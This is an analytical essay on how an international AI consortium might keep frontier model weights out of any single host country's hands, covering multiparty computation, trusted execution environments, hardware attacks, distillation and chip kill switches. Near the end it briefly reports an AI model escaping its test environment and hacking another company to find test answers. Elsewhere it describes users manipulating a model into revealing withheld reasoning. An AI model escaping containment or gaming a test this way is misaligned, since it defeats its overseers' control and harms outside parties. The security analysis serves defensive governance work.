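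Network delay would slow the model even more. Each round of SOAL's approximation for normalisation takes three multiplications in sequence, and the members have to exchange messages for each one. With two rounds per normalisation and two normalisations per layer, a 90-layer model needs 1,080 exchanges per token. At 60 milliseconds each, these exchanges take 65 seconds, not counting those for softmax, activation functions or matrix multiplications. A 500-token answer would take at least nine hours. Founders could process many questions at once so that they share the delay, but each question would add more data to exchange.

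Putting all the machines in one building would shorten the delay, but the host could then seize them all, as with a model split by layers. Protocols that need fewer exchanges, such as SMASH, look more promising for a consortium. A few such improvements would not make these systems as fast as ordinary computing, though, and nobody seems to have shown that one can run a frontier-scale model on machines in different countries.

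Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which only a few blocks of weights process each token. This saves less computation under MPC because the choice of blocks can reveal information about the secret activations. The simplest safe method is to run every block and secretly select the right results. *SecMoE* (2026) instead selects the weights secretly before computing, which avoids part of that work.

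*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that protected hardware is the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. That seems right for a frontier model that must answer questions every day. A consortium willing to wait hours for an answer might use MPC for a few exceptional requests, once someone has built an MPC system large enough to run the model.

Training is far less realistic. At 6 GB per token, a training run on ten trillion tokens would send 60 billion terabytes for the forward passes alone. A terabit-per-second line would take about 15,000 years to carry that much data, compared with a month when the founders split the model by layers.

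Existing work on encrypted training mostly protects the training data or a small part of the model. *Felid* (2026) uses an encrypted weight matrix in the network's classification head. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the server fine-tunes a model whose original weights it can read. A consortium would therefore have to train its model another way and split the weights into shares only afterwards, when the host might already have a readable copy.

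### Smaller tasks that are practical now

Duan and colleagues kept the weights of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network with about 60 million parameters, in Shamir shares and ran it in 4.5 seconds per image. They also tested their system with five parties and over a wide-area network. A consortium could use similar methods for a small classifier that screens requests to the main model, so that the host could not study the classifier's weights to find ways around it.

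The founders could also combine confidential safety scores. Each would split its score into shares, and adding all the shares would give the total without revealing who gave which score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) similarly suggests running the language model on protected hardware and using MPC or homomorphic encryption for small steps such as adding up scores.

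Keeping just one layer of a large model in secret shares and running the rest normally would take much less computation than sharing every layer, and the founders would have to cooperate for each use. But the host could read all the other layers and retrain the missing one, as Martic and colleagues did in their tests.

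## Running the model inside protected hardware

Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption keep the weights hidden during computation, but they make a frontier model far too slow for daily use. A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on hardware instead. It is an isolated area of a processor where a program can compute on unencrypted weights while the hardware keeps everyone else out, including the machine's owner. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement identifying the hardware and the software running on it. The other founders could check the attestation and release the key to the weights only to a program they had approved.

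Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating three roles: running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. In Forethought's project, the host would run the chips, a manufacturer such as Intel or NVIDIA would secure them, and the quorum would control the weights.

### One session, step by step

In the public-key design, each founder holds a share of the private key x, and the hidden weight key and gʳ sit next to the encrypted file. A session could go as follows:

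1. The host loads the approved program into a TEE, and the processor calculates the program's fingerprint.
2. The program makes a fresh pair of keys for the session. The private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The processor signs an attestation that includes the fingerprint and the session's public key. The graphics processors (GPUs), which will do most of the calculation, sign their own.
4. The host sends the attestations to the founders, with a request that states the model version, the purpose and the end date.
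5. Each founder checks them. If it consents, its hardware security module raises gʳ to the power of its share, and the founder encrypts the result with the session's public key.
6. The program combines six results, recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE. It then compares their fingerprint with the root that the founders signed.
7. The program answers questions until its permission runs out, then erases the weights and the keys.

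The host relays all the messages but can't read the founders' replies, because only the program has the session's private key. Nobody reconstructs x, so a thief who broke into the TEE would get this version of the model but not the others.

The founders' checks in step 5 have to cover several things:

| Part of the attestation | What it should match | What the host could do if nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
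| Program fingerprint | The approved version | Run a program that copies the weights |
| Debugging setting | Off | Watch the program from outside |
| Chip identity | The founders' list of chips | Use a chip it has already broken into |
| Firmware version | The latest secure version | Exploit a known flaw |
| Session's public key | The key used for the reply | Substitute its own key and read the reply |
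| Random number | The one the founder has just sent | Reuse an old attestation |

This resembles a design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, except that their design uses a single key-management service to check the attestation and release the key. The two companies warn that a thief who took over the right administrator's account could edit the service's rules and decrypt the weights. With a quorum, the thief would need to do this in six countries. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends a smaller version of the same idea, in which employees have no permanent access to critical systems and must ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason.

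Six governments can't approve every restart, though. If a project had 10,000 servers and each failed once a year, about 27 would need the weight key again every day. The quorum could instead unlock a few servers, also running in TEEs, that would give the weight key to any machine running the approved program on an approved chip.

As with the cryptographic methods, none of this restrains six founders who collude.

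### What the approved program must refuse

A TEE does not stop a badly written program inside it from leaking the weights. The program has to read the weights, so the founders must make sure that it uses them only to answer questions. It should accept questions and return text through one narrow channel, with no way to write logs, copy its memory or send files elsewhere.

The host could fine-tune the model without altering its stored weights if it loaded an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. The program should therefore reject any adapter that a quorum hasn't signed. When the founders approve fine-tuning, the program should encrypt the new version with their public key before it leaves the TEE.

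The founders could enforce an end date by issuing permits, each signed by six of them and valid for, say, 20 million tokens on one machine. Their computers would renew the permits automatically, and any four founders could stop the model by switching off their renewals. The program shouldn't rely on a clock to enforce the end date if the host can set that clock.

Erasing the weights is harder to guarantee. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's technology, points out that confidential computing (the industry's name for computing inside TEEs) does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host machine can stop the program at will. Freezing the program would prevent the model from answering more questions, but it would also prevent the program from erasing the weights, which could stay in the chips' memory for as long as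 the power was on.

The same program can protect the founders' questions. In one version of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, users encrypt their questions so that only the TEE can read them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an online essay, notes that a subpoena then can't force the provider to hand them over. Canada could use a model in an American data centre without showing its questions to the United States, which is impossible when the United States runs the first layers of a split model. But nobody could then see misuse from outside the TEE, so the program would have to screen the questions itself.

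### How the founders agree on the program

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and works with many models. All parties can then read its source code and don't have to audit a new program for every new model.

Reading the source code isn't enough, because whoever builds the program from it could add something. The proposed solution is a reproducible build, which gives exactly the same file every time. One founder builds the program and publishes it, the others build it from the same source, and all of them compare the results. The comparison has to cover the compiled program, the software packaged with it and the final image that the TEE loads. Where an exact match is impossible, the founders can use tools that compare the finished program with its source, but that takes more judgement.

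The audit must also cover software that the founders didn't write, such as the operating system and the libraries that run neural networks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing everything the program doesn't need. They also cite a 2016 demonstration that developers were downloading tools for building protected programs over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them.

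Old versions are also dangerous. Even after auditors find a flaw in version 3, the host could restart it and request the key with a genuine attestation. Under a 6-of-9 rule, the host can't get the key once four founders have removed that version from their lists. But six founders must approve a replacement, so an urgent repair could leave the model offline while governments study the new code.

### What current GPUs protect

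NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU works with a TEE on an Intel or AMD processor. The processor encrypts its memory, and the two chips encrypt the data that passes between them. In NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, the GPUs inside a server also encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection that links them (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

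The weights still have to be readable somewhere. According to Gu and colleagues, code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory while the GPU works on them. Barriers inside the chip keep the host's software away from that memory, which is hard to reach physically because it sits in the same package as the processor. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too, but their list of encrypted connections omits it, and their study assumes the hardware is secure.

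A server with eight B200 GPUs, the kind Asad and Grunseid tested, has about 1,460 gigabytes of usable GPU memory. That is enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight but not at two, so the two-terabyte file would need at least two servers. They did not measure protected traffic between servers, which they consider structurally harder. The largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters.

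### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran each test twice on the same server, with protection on and off:

| Test | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, with answers of only 256 tokens | About 14% |
| 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
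| 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, adapted software | Usually around 1% or less |
| Training models of about 40 billion parameters on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The protection hardly slows the calculation. On a single GPU, most of the delay comes from communication with the CPU, because each instruction to start a piece of work takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 of these instructions for each step of the answer, and the step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. Bundling the instructions avoids most of this delay. Encrypting the traffic between several GPUs adds further delay.

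At the heaviest load tested, the protected eight-GPU server produced about 5,700 tokens per second. At that rate, a permit for 20 million tokens would last about an hour.

Earlier results on the H100 were less favourable. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found 45 to 70% higher throughput without protection, but its tests repeatedly swapped models in and out of a single GPU, and encryption slows loading. A consortium that ran one model for weeks would seldom face that delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput, although the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected.

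Speed is therefore not a serious objection to running a model this way, at least on a single server. The published tests provide much less evidence about training a frontier model on thousands of linked servers.

### Designs for untrusted operators

Anthropic says it is researching and building confidential computing, and gives the security of its model weights as one of two main reasons. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, told an industry conference that models able to find software bugs would give defenders a permanent advantage, but that a leak of the weights would reverse that advantage overnight. He presented confidential computing as the way to protect the weights.

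An older prototype came closer to a consortium's situation. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes the institute and the company Mithril Security's demonstration of a hypothetical lease, in which an untrusted borrower runs the owner's model on the borrower's machines. An Intel TEE was meant to hide the weights from the borrower, report how much the borrower used the model and let the owner switch it off. The institute suggested the United States could lease models to its allies this way, but said the prototype wasn't necessarily ready for use because it ran on ordinary processors and still needed protection against some hardware attacks.

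In Forethought's project, the United States would be the borrower. It would have far greater means to attack the hardware than an ally leasing an American model would, and the hardware's manufacturers would be American companies.

### The host has the machines

TEE makers mainly promise protection against someone who controls the software, and they promise less against physical attacks. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and does not stop them from altering or replaying data. NVIDIA assumes a stronger attacker in some respects, including a host that intercepts traffic or removes GPUs, but Gu and colleagues note that it excludes attacks that open the chip package. Such attacks are difficult and often destroy the chip, but a state with tens of thousands of chips could accept losing some.

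Researchers broke into several server TEEs in 2025 by attacking the hardware. The attack most relevant to AI was *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which reportedly worked against current Intel and AMD server processors. It used less than $1,000 in equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such attacks at about $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them forge attestations and run GPU work without any protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks.

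The design of the processors' memory encryption made this possible. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel weakened the encryption when moving it from personal computers to servers, so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told them that it can't fix existing processors with an update.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are outside what the product is meant to prevent. AMD takes the same view, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel advises anyone who relies on a TEE to find out how well its operator protects it physically, and adds that an optional feature of some newer processors helps against one of the other 2025 attacks. Academic designs often leave physical attacks out of scope too. One example is *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of large models, which trusts the H100's hardware.

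Other attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

A single forged attestation would be disastrous for the consortium because it would let the host obtain the key. The host could simulate the approved program on an ordinary computer and send the founders an attestation with the right fingerprint. Six founders would then follow their procedure correctly and send the key to the host without seeing anything wrong.

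RAND's report on securing weights recommends TEEs for defending the most dangerous models against states, under conditions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks, and generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. The program inside must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. Based on their makers' statements, ordinary server processors don't appear to meet the condition on physical attacks.

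### The manufacturer's signature

A founder trusts an attestation because the manufacturer vouches for the key that signed it. Gu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. NVIDIA also signs the built-in software (firmware) that sets up the protection. The chip checks that signature before running the firmware. Intel and AMD similarly certify the attestation keys of their processors.

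All three companies have their headquarters in the United States. If the United States defected, it could order one of them to certify a key made on an ordinary computer as if it belonged to a genuine chip. The resulting attestation would pass the founders' checks, and the host wouldn't need to attack any hardware. The United States could also demand firmware that leaks the weights. The attestation would identify the firmware running on the chip, but the founders would still depend on the manufacturer to tell them what that firmware does.

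A company might resist such an order. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. But that dispute was public and concerned a single phone. If a manufacturer's government considered control of AGI a matter of national survival, the other founders could hardly count on the manufacturer to resist the order, or even to tell them about it.

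The founders can't avoid trusting the manufacturer by refusing all updates either. Intel (2025) announced high-severity flaws in the TEEs of its Xeon 6 processors and issued updates to fix them. A consortium using these processors would have to trust Intel's new code or leave the flaws unfixed.

### Listing and inspecting the chips

A consortium can make attestations harder to forge by accepting them only from particular chips. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an organisation signs a certificate for the identity number of each processor it guards, and anyone checking an attestation compares that number with the one in the attestation. An attestation made with a key stolen from another processor fails, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor. The check takes about five milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Intel's own version is for Intel chips,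 and AMD's is mainly for cloud companies. Sakurai's tool covers only processors, so a consortium would need a similar list for its GPUs.

Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot reach the organisation's machines and that the manufacturer is honest. A defecting host could break both assumptions. The founders could guard against false certificates by recording every processor's attestation key when they install it and accepting no other. But these keys change with each security update, so inspectors would have to return after each one or take the manufacturer's word for the new keys.

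The founders would also need to control access to the listed machines. Inspectors from several countries could follow the chips from delivery to disposal and allow nobody near a server alone. With 27 repairs a day, this would require a large permanent staff. The inspections would make a secret attack much riskier for the host, because one suspicious visit could lead the other members to stop the permits. But the inspectors would have to watch all equipment entering the building, since hobbyists can buy the equipment used in the TEE.fail attack second-hand.

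Inspectors couldn't stop the host's soldiers from expelling them. If that happened, the other founders could refuse to release any more keys, but the machines already running would still have the weights in memory. The host could freeze those machines and take its time attacking the chips.

### Sealed enclosures

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a machine, which helps against an employee who wants to avoid discovery but not against a host that has already announced its defection. A tamper-responding enclosure cuts the power when someone opens it. With its own battery and timer, it could also cut the power when the founders' permits stopped arriving, even if the program were frozen. Chaum proposed a similar sealed vault in 1982.

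Chaum's vault was small, whereas each server in a data centre would have to shed a lot of heat. Asad and Grunseid measured roughly 700 watts for a busy B200, so eight GPUs alone would produce about 5.6 kilowatts. The enclosure would need openings for cooling, power and network cables. Every false alarm would also shut down part of the model. Reuel and colleagues list tamper-resistant hardware among the open problems of technical AI governance.

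### Several makers and open designs

Buying chips from several manufacturers helps only if an attacker has to defeat all of them. If the model can run on either Intel or AMD processors, an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. The consortium could require attestations from both before releasing the key, but the weights would still be readable on some manufacturer's GPUs. To prevent that, each manufacturer's chips would have to hold only shares of the weights and compute jointly with the others, which would reintroduce the delays of multiparty computation.

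The manufacturers would also have to be in different countries. Arm, a British company, has its own TEE design, but Sakurai had to test it on an emulator because no production hardware was available. The four founding countries with chip industries might together be able to supply a chip that no single government could secretly alter. Designing it would take years, and it would have to compete with the best American GPUs.

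An open design would at least let the founders study what they were trusting. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct NVIDIA's system from patents, open-source drivers and experiments, and still couldn't be certain which of two internal processors performs attestation. They also found security problems, which they reported to NVIDIA.

But published plans don't prove that a factory followed them. The founders could cut open a sample of chips, destroying them in the process, but a single altered chip is enough to expose the weights. If the host had tampered with one of 100,000 GPUs, inspecting 459 at random this way would have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it.

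### Licences built into the chip

The approved program enforces the permits described above, but the chip itself could enforce them instead, by blocking large calculations unless it has a current licence signed by six founders. This would give the founders some control over the computers as well as the model. If the United States seized its data centres, the chips there would stop doing large calculations when their licences ran out, so it couldn't use them to train a replacement model.

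Under the proposal in Forethought's note, each country would have a way to destroy chips. Licences would be milder, because the founders could renew them after settling the dispute, so Washington might find them easier to accept. They wouldn't protect weights that the host had already copied, since it could run those on unlicensed chips. A manufacturer could also issue firmware that ignored the licences. Reuel and colleagues also list enforcing limits on the use of computing power as an open problem.

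### Protected hardware in two countries

Dividing the model as well may be the most promising arrangement. The United States could run the first half of the layers in TEEs on its territory, and Canada could run the second half in TEEs on its own territory. Each half would have its own key, which the founders would release only to listed machines in the right country. If the United States forged an attestation or broke open its chips, it would get only the first half. Canada could switch off the second half, and Canadian inspectors would know whether the machines requesting the second key were in Canada.

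The TEEs would also encrypt the activations that pass between the countries, so neither host could use them to reconstruct the other's layers. If each crossing took 60 milliseconds, a user would get at most about eight tokens per second, compared with two tokens per second with nine countries. Eight tokens per second would be tolerable for many purposes.

The host might still retrain the missing half, and half a model is a much better starting point than a ninth. Splitting the model among more countries would leave each host with less of it, but every extra border would slow the model down.

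## Copies and substitutes that the scheme does not cover

Secret shares, split layers and protected hardware guard the weights only after the consortium has put these protections in place. A host that plans to defect can look for a readable copy made earlier, or it can build a similar model without copying any weights.

### Readable copies from training

A training cluster contains many copies of the weights. Engineers commonly divide the chips into groups, each of which has a full copy and processes different training examples. After every step, the groups combine their corrections and apply them to all the copies, which keeps the copies identical. A cluster of 100,000 chips in groups of 1,000 has 100 copies, and the host needs only one of them to have the full model.

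The training software also regularly saves a checkpoint, a file from which it can resume after a failure. A checkpoint contains the weights and the records that the optimiser uses to adjust them. With Adam, they typically take up about 12 bytes per parameter in total, or 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Hourly checkpoints for five months would fill 43 petabytes, so engineers delete most of them but keep some in case they have to go back to an earlier point. A thief doesn't need the optimiser's records and can round the weights, which brings the file back down to two terabytes.

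More readable copies appear once developers start to test and use the model:

| Place | Why the weights are readable there | What custody would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The chips calculate with them | Protected hardware, or layers in several countries |
| Checkpoint storage | The software restarts from them | Encryption before the file leaves the cluster |
| The contracted company's machines | Engineers correct, compress and fine-tune the model | Tools that change the model without exporting it |
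| Test machines | Evaluators run the model and may retrain it to look for dangerous abilities | The same protection as in daily use |
| Serving machines | The model answers questions | Protected hardware, or layers in several countries |

Few people at the contracted company need direct access to the weights, as Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Limiting access to a small group protects well against disloyal staff, but the host's government could order that group to hand over a copy. All the contractors suggested in Forethought's note are American or have an American parent company.

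Custody also has to cover smaller models made from the main one. AI companies routinely train cheaper versions of their models on the outputs of the originals, a technique called distillation, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that one early example, DistilBERT, was 40% smaller than the language model it learned from and achieved 97% of its performance. A frontier model may not shrink as well, but if a project secured its best model and left a good distilled version on ordinary servers, the host would still have much of what it wanted.

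### One version after another

Developers replace frontier models often, and they may start training a new version from the weights of an earlier one, which they must first unlock. If the project spends two of every three months training this way, the weights it is supposed to keep locked are readable on the training cluster during those months.

The host doesn't have to wait until a version is finished either. If a run takes T months on all the project's chips, a host that has a fraction h of those chips and seizes a checkpoint from a fraction f of the way through needs about

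T(1 - f) / h

months to complete it. This assumes that the host also has the training data and code. For a five-month run and a host with half the chips, the formula gives:

| What the host has | Training left to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The finished weights | None | None |
| A checkpoint from 90% of the way through | 10% | 1 month |
| A checkpoint from halfway through | 50% | 5 months |
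| Only the data and the methods | 100% | 10 months |

Locking version 4 of the model gives little protection if a late checkpoint of version 5 is on an ordinary disk in the host's data centre. If the project locks each version only on the day it is finished, the host could already have saved a copy from the day before.

To prevent this, the founders would need custody from the first step of training:

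1. They approve the training program and the list of chips before the run starts.
2. The program runs in protected hardware, or the founders hold different layers in different countries.
3. The program encrypts each checkpoint before saving it, and only approved machines can get the key to resume.
4. Engineers fine-tune, compress and distil the model inside the same protected system.
5. Every new version stays encrypted under the founders' public key whenever it leaves that system.

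Published tests of protected training cover only much smaller models on a single server, and training in shards would need terabit-per-second lines between the countries. Nobody is publicly known to have trained a frontier model under either kind of custody. Engineers would also find either kind unpleasant to work under, because they normally want to look at the weights to find out why a run has gone wrong.

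### Learning from the model's answers

Distillation also works on someone else's model. The copier sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The copier never sees the original weights, so shares, commitments and sealed chips do not prevent this.

In 2026, American companies and agencies reported distillation on a large scale. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The largest of the three campaigns switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours of their release, according to DQ Channels' *Anthropic flags industrial scale distillation attacks*. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million conversations.

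Three US government agencies made broader accusations in a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and concluded that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their costs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that one of the six, Z.AI, had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning.

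Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully prevent this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes people who extracted reasoning that the company normally withholds. They manipulated their exchanges with the model so that it reproduced the hidden text. They did not break the company's encryption or get into a database.

Most of these claims come from companies that lose business to the accused, or from those companies' government. China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. The number of conversations also doesn't show how much the copier's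 model improved, and Techzine cautions that Alibaba's campaign may not have succeeded.

Even so, a host would find distillation much easier than these companies did. They had to disguise themselves and spread their questions over thousands of accounts, whereas the United States would be a legitimate user of the project's model. The amount of text is also small for a data centre. At an average of 500 tokens per answer, 16 million exchanges come to eight billion tokens. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, one protected eight-GPU server could generate ten billion in 20 days. A frontier model might run more slowly, but the host would have thousands of servers.

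The other founders could ration the American government's use of the model. Ten billion tokens would take 500 of the 20-million-token permits described earlier, and the other founders could refuse to issue that many. But American companies would use the model too, and the government could order them to hand over their records. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers already buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

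The US agencies also recommend giving suspected copiers varied or less detailed answers, or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. A consortium would find it very hard to do this to its largest shareholder.

Distillation is a limited substitute, though. The host needs a capable model to train and the chips to train it on, and it can collect answers only until the other founders stop the original. The result may also be worse than the original. Some people attribute the rapid progress of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3 to distillation, but Tom's Hardware describes them as not quite as capable as the best American models. Distillation would mainly save the United States time on training a replacement.

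### Training a replacement

If the United States defects without a checkpoint, it still has half of the project's chips, the people who know how to train the model and probably the code. Repeating a five-month run with half the chips would take ten months, or five if its researchers had meanwhile found a way to train twice as efficiently. MacAskill expects the largest runs to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if current trends continue, but much of that money buys chips, which the United States would already have.

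A government that has seized the data centres might not have to start from nothing. Companies that already build frontier models would presumably bring their expertise to the project and keep their older models, whose weights the founders never locked. Forethought's draft treaty would stop these companies from continuing on their own, because members need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. But the treaty doesn't require them to give up their existing weights, and the government would not feel bound by the training limit.

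Encryption does not protect methods that people already know. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published a plan in 2026 for a US–China agreement to slow AI development, makes a similar point in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, so he prefers restrictions under which any extra computing power can be destroyed if the agreement fails.

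### Waiting for an open model

The host could also wait until someone else publishes a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. If that gap applied to the consortium's model, anyone might be able to download a similar model before the United States finished repeating the training run.

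But the estimate describes a market in which many companies compete, and some of them may be learning from the closed models' answers. Forethought's project is meant to end that market. Its members would stop training frontier models elsewhere, other countries would have strong reasons to stop too, and the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. If this worked, open models would probably fall further behind. But if China stayed outside and kept publishing its models, the gap might remain short, in which case the encryption would protect a lead of only a few months.

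If the United States, as host, defected, its aim would be to control an AGI that other countries lack, and a model that they can all download wouldn't give it that. With half of the project's chips, however, it could run far more copies of an open model than most countries could, or train the model further.

### What a delay is worth

If the host has no readable copy of the model, a lock on the stored weights gives it a good reason not to defect. Suppose the United States seizes the data centres on its territory and then needs ten months to train a replacement. During that time it would be without the model, while the other founders could unlock their own copy and run it on the other half of the project's chips, provided the unlocking rule doesn't give the United States a veto.

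One readable copy defeats this argument, and the host can wait to obtain one until the model is running on its territory or an engineer leaves a checkpoint unencrypted. The other founders can't verify that no such copy exists, so they would be relying on a ten-month delay without knowing whether they had it.

The value of the delay also depends on how fast AI is improving. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that a six-month gap between developers is not a big deal at an ordinary pace, but that even a small lead could become very large during an intelligence explosion. In that case, ten months could decide which country builds far more powerful systems first, so the lock would matter greatly, but the host would also have the strongest reason to make a secret copy beforehand. If progress is slower, the host gains less by defecting, and the founders may decide that the lock isn't worth the trouble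 it causes their researchers.

Encrypting the weights is most useful when nobody needs to run the model. If the founders' tests showed that a new model was dangerous, they could encrypt it, delete the readable copies they know about and agree to leave it alone until they understood it better. This would disrupt little of their daily work. A host could still have a copy, but only if it had decided to keep one before the founders shelved the model.

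### Thieves from outside

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for protecting model weights, from SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs and untargeted attacks, to SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. According to AI Frontiers, such a state could assign a thousand or more people to the attack. They could hack the network while also recruiting employees, tampering with hardware through suppliers, and studying the building's power use and radio emissions for clues about the model. The state might also send people to break in.

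AI Frontiers describes defences like those used for highly classified work, including thick-walled buildings, computers with no outside connection, separate working areas and a ban on phones. Background checks can take years, and many researchers might fail them, because by some measures nearly half of the best come from China. The US National Security Agency began requiring a quorum of two people to approve sensitive actions after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013.

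This isolation would be hard to maintain in Forethought's project, because the plan also includes selling access to its models to people in many countries. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it questions. Cryptographers, by contrast, have decades of experience with keys that stay secret after 100 million uses.

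An international project's extra custodians may help a thief, as MacAskill fears, depending on what they hold. The following table gives a thief's chance of getting the model, assuming that the chance of breaking into each country is the same and that the break-ins are independent. The last column also assumes that the thief already has the encrypted file.

| Chance of breaking into one country | One country has a readable copy | All nine have readable copies | Nine key shares, any six of which unlock |
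|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 37% | About one in 870,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 87% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% | 25% |

Dividing the key makes the model harder to steal than a single readable copy until the chance of breaking into any one country reaches about 68%, when the thief can probably break into most of them. But if the model is also running in readable form in one data centre, the thief can ignore the shares and target that data centre, with a 20% chance of success (the 20% row). With readable copies in both the United States and Canada, the chance rises to 36%.

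Break-ins in nine countries are not really independent, because governments buy the same software and hardware. If there is a 2% chance that one flaw exposes all nine, the chance of theft is at least 2%, however small the figure in the table's last column. AI could make such flaws easier to find. 80,000 Hours recounts how, in 2026, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. A consortium has to consider that its own model might attack the systems that guard it.

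### Where the data centres are

Forethought's note puts half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill chose this split partly to win American support and partly because electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the United States. The split matters as much as the encryption because it determines how quickly a defecting host could train a replacement model. A host with half the chips would need ten months to repeat a five-month training run, and a host with a fifth of them would need 25.

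The other founders also need their half of the chips to use the model after a defection. If all the chips were in the United States, they would have the right to unlock the weights but nowhere to run them. However, every additional country that runs the model in readable form is another possible thief and another target. Protected hardware or split layers would reduce that risk, so the founders need these protections on allied territory too.

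Kokotajlo goes further and suggests that the United States and China build new data centres in third countries. In his example, the Americans build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each could move against the other's data centres with less risk of world war than if it had to fire missiles at the other's home territory. He expects the staff would destroy their chips before letting a rival capture them.

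In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours doubts that Canadians would accept foreign data centres that might be attacked. Kokotajlo answers that some other country would, in return for money or influence over AI. In Forethought's project, moving American chips to Canada would shift some of the host's power from the United States to Canada. The United States would also lose much of its reason to join.

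### Off-switches for every founder

The founders' kill switches would act on the chips, so unlike the encrypted weights, they could stop a host from training a replacement as well as from running a stolen copy.

If a switch depends on sending a signal, the host can easily defeat it by cutting the cable. Chips that need a current licence avoid this problem. Kokotajlo suggests a version in which the rival country sends the codes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that chips have operating licences. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

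The switches also have to be on enough chips. A host could copy the weights to a few servers outside the project before seizing those inside it. It could then run the model, but not the vast number of copies that would make an AGI decisive. It would need many more chips for that, and the draft treaty gives member countries the right to buy their own frontier chips. The founders could require switches on those chips too. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the world's useful computing power for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect.

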